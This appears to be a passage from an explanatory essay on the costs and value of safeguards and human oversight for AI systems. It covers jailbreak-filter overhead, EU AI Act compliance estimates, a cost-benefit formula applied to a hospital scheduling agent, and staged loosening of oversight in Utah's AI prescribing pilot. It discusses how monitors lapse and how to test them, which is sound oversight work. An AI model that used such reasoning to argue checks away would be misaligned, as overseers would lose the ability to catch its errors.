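Most published figures on the overhead of AI safeguards come from the companies that build them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that filters against universal jailbreaks added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that uses little computing to screen everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more. It reports that the improved system needed a fortieth of the computing of a single large filter and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. High overhead in one year is therefore a poor reason to give up on a safeguard.

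False blocks and delays cost money too. Auto mode wrongly blocked about 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's test, and each false block makes the agent try again. Human review is slower. If the hospital's clerk spends 15 seconds on each of 200 prompts, she loses 50 minutes a shift. At £20 an hour, with one shift every day, that comes to about £6,000 a year, and more if she reads each prompt carefully.

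When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of complying. For an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5% to 9% of the price in total. It expected human oversight to cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These forecasts predate the final law and its 2026 amendments, and nobody can compare them with actual spending until the duties apply.

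Average costs also obscure which companies bear the greatest burden. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a supporting study for the Commission, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A large supplier can spread that cost over many products, but a small one may have only one product.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard is worth having if

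Δ*p* × *L* + *V* > *C*

Here Δ*p* is how much it lowers the yearly chance of some harm, *L* is the loss if that harm happens, *V* is the yearly value of the better decisions it leads to, and *C* is its yearly cost, including false alarms and delay.

Suppose the hospital pays £20,000 a year for a technician to compare the appointment database with the previous day's copy every morning. Without this check, the agent has a 1% chance each year of corrupting thousands of records before anyone notices, which would cost £2 million. The check cuts the chance to 0.1%, which saves £18,000 a year on average.

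The check also helps the hospital decide whether to keep each new version of the agent. If four versions arrive each year, and each has a 5% chance of a smaller fault that would cost £25,000 before staff noticed it without the check, going back to the old version at once saves £5,000 a year on average. This brings the total benefit to £23,000, so the check is only just worth its cost.

The answer changes a great deal if the hospital has misjudged the chance or the size of the loss.

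| Yearly chance, without and with the check | Loss | Total yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | £2 million | £23,000 | £3,000 |
| 0.2% and 0.02% | £2 million | £8,600 | −£11,400 |
| 1% and 0.1% | £20 million | £185,000 | £165,000 |
| 0.2% and 0.02% | £20 million | £41,000 | £21,000 |
| 1% and 1%, because nobody reads the results | £20 million | £0 | −£20,000 |

The hospital can't tell from experience which row it is in, because five years without a disaster would be 95% likely if the yearly chance of one were 1%, and 99% likely if it were 0.2%. There will be no disaster to find in almost every year, so staff looking for unnecessary work might well propose dropping the check. The hospital would learn more by corrupting a test copy of the database and seeing whether the technician notices. If she doesn't, the check is worthless, however large the possible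 loss.

For extreme losses, the formula can justify almost any level of spending. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a £10 billion catastrophe by one in a million is worth £10,000 a year, and one that lowers it by one in a thousand is worth £10 million. Nobody can measure either reduction directly, so a developer could pick the number that suits it. Developers can still measure whether a safeguard stops the attacks it targets and what it costs to run. They should adopt cheap safeguards that work in these tests without waiting for an agreed estimate of catastrophic risk.

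### Loosening oversight in stages

Checking everything is most valuable when a system is new and nobody knows how often it goes wrong. Utah applies this idea in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

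Suppose the physicians find no serious errors. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 clean cases show that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 show that it is probably below 0.6%. An AI that made a serious error in one case in 100 would have a 37% chance of passing the first 100 cases without one, but less than a 1% chance of passing all 500. An AI that made one in 1,000 would pass all 500 about 61% of the time.

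These figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice half, 500 clean reviews show only that the true error rate is probably below 1.2%. Physicians who approve one sensible prescription after another may stop reading closely, as the testers of Claude Code did, so the pilot should include some deliberately wrong prescriptions. Reviewers who see only the AI's records can't tell whether a patient left something out, or whether the treatment later caused a bad reaction.

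An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, but for blood thinners it could put six in every 1,000 patients at risk of a dangerous bleed. The evidence also covers only the drugs and software that the physicians reviewed. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. If the state used the same schedule there, 500 cases would average only two or three per drug.

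Physicians check a weekly sample to catch later changes. If they check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 5%, they have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and 95% within three weeks. A major update should therefore return the AI to an earlier stage, in which a physician approves each prescription.

Utah should not loosen oversight just because an AI has reached its 500th patient, since a bad system can do that too. It could, for example, loosen oversight only if physicians find no more than one serious error in the 500 cases. If physicians catch every error, that rule would stop an AI with an error rate of one in 100 about 96% of the time, and pass an AI with a rate of one in 1,000 about 91% of the time.
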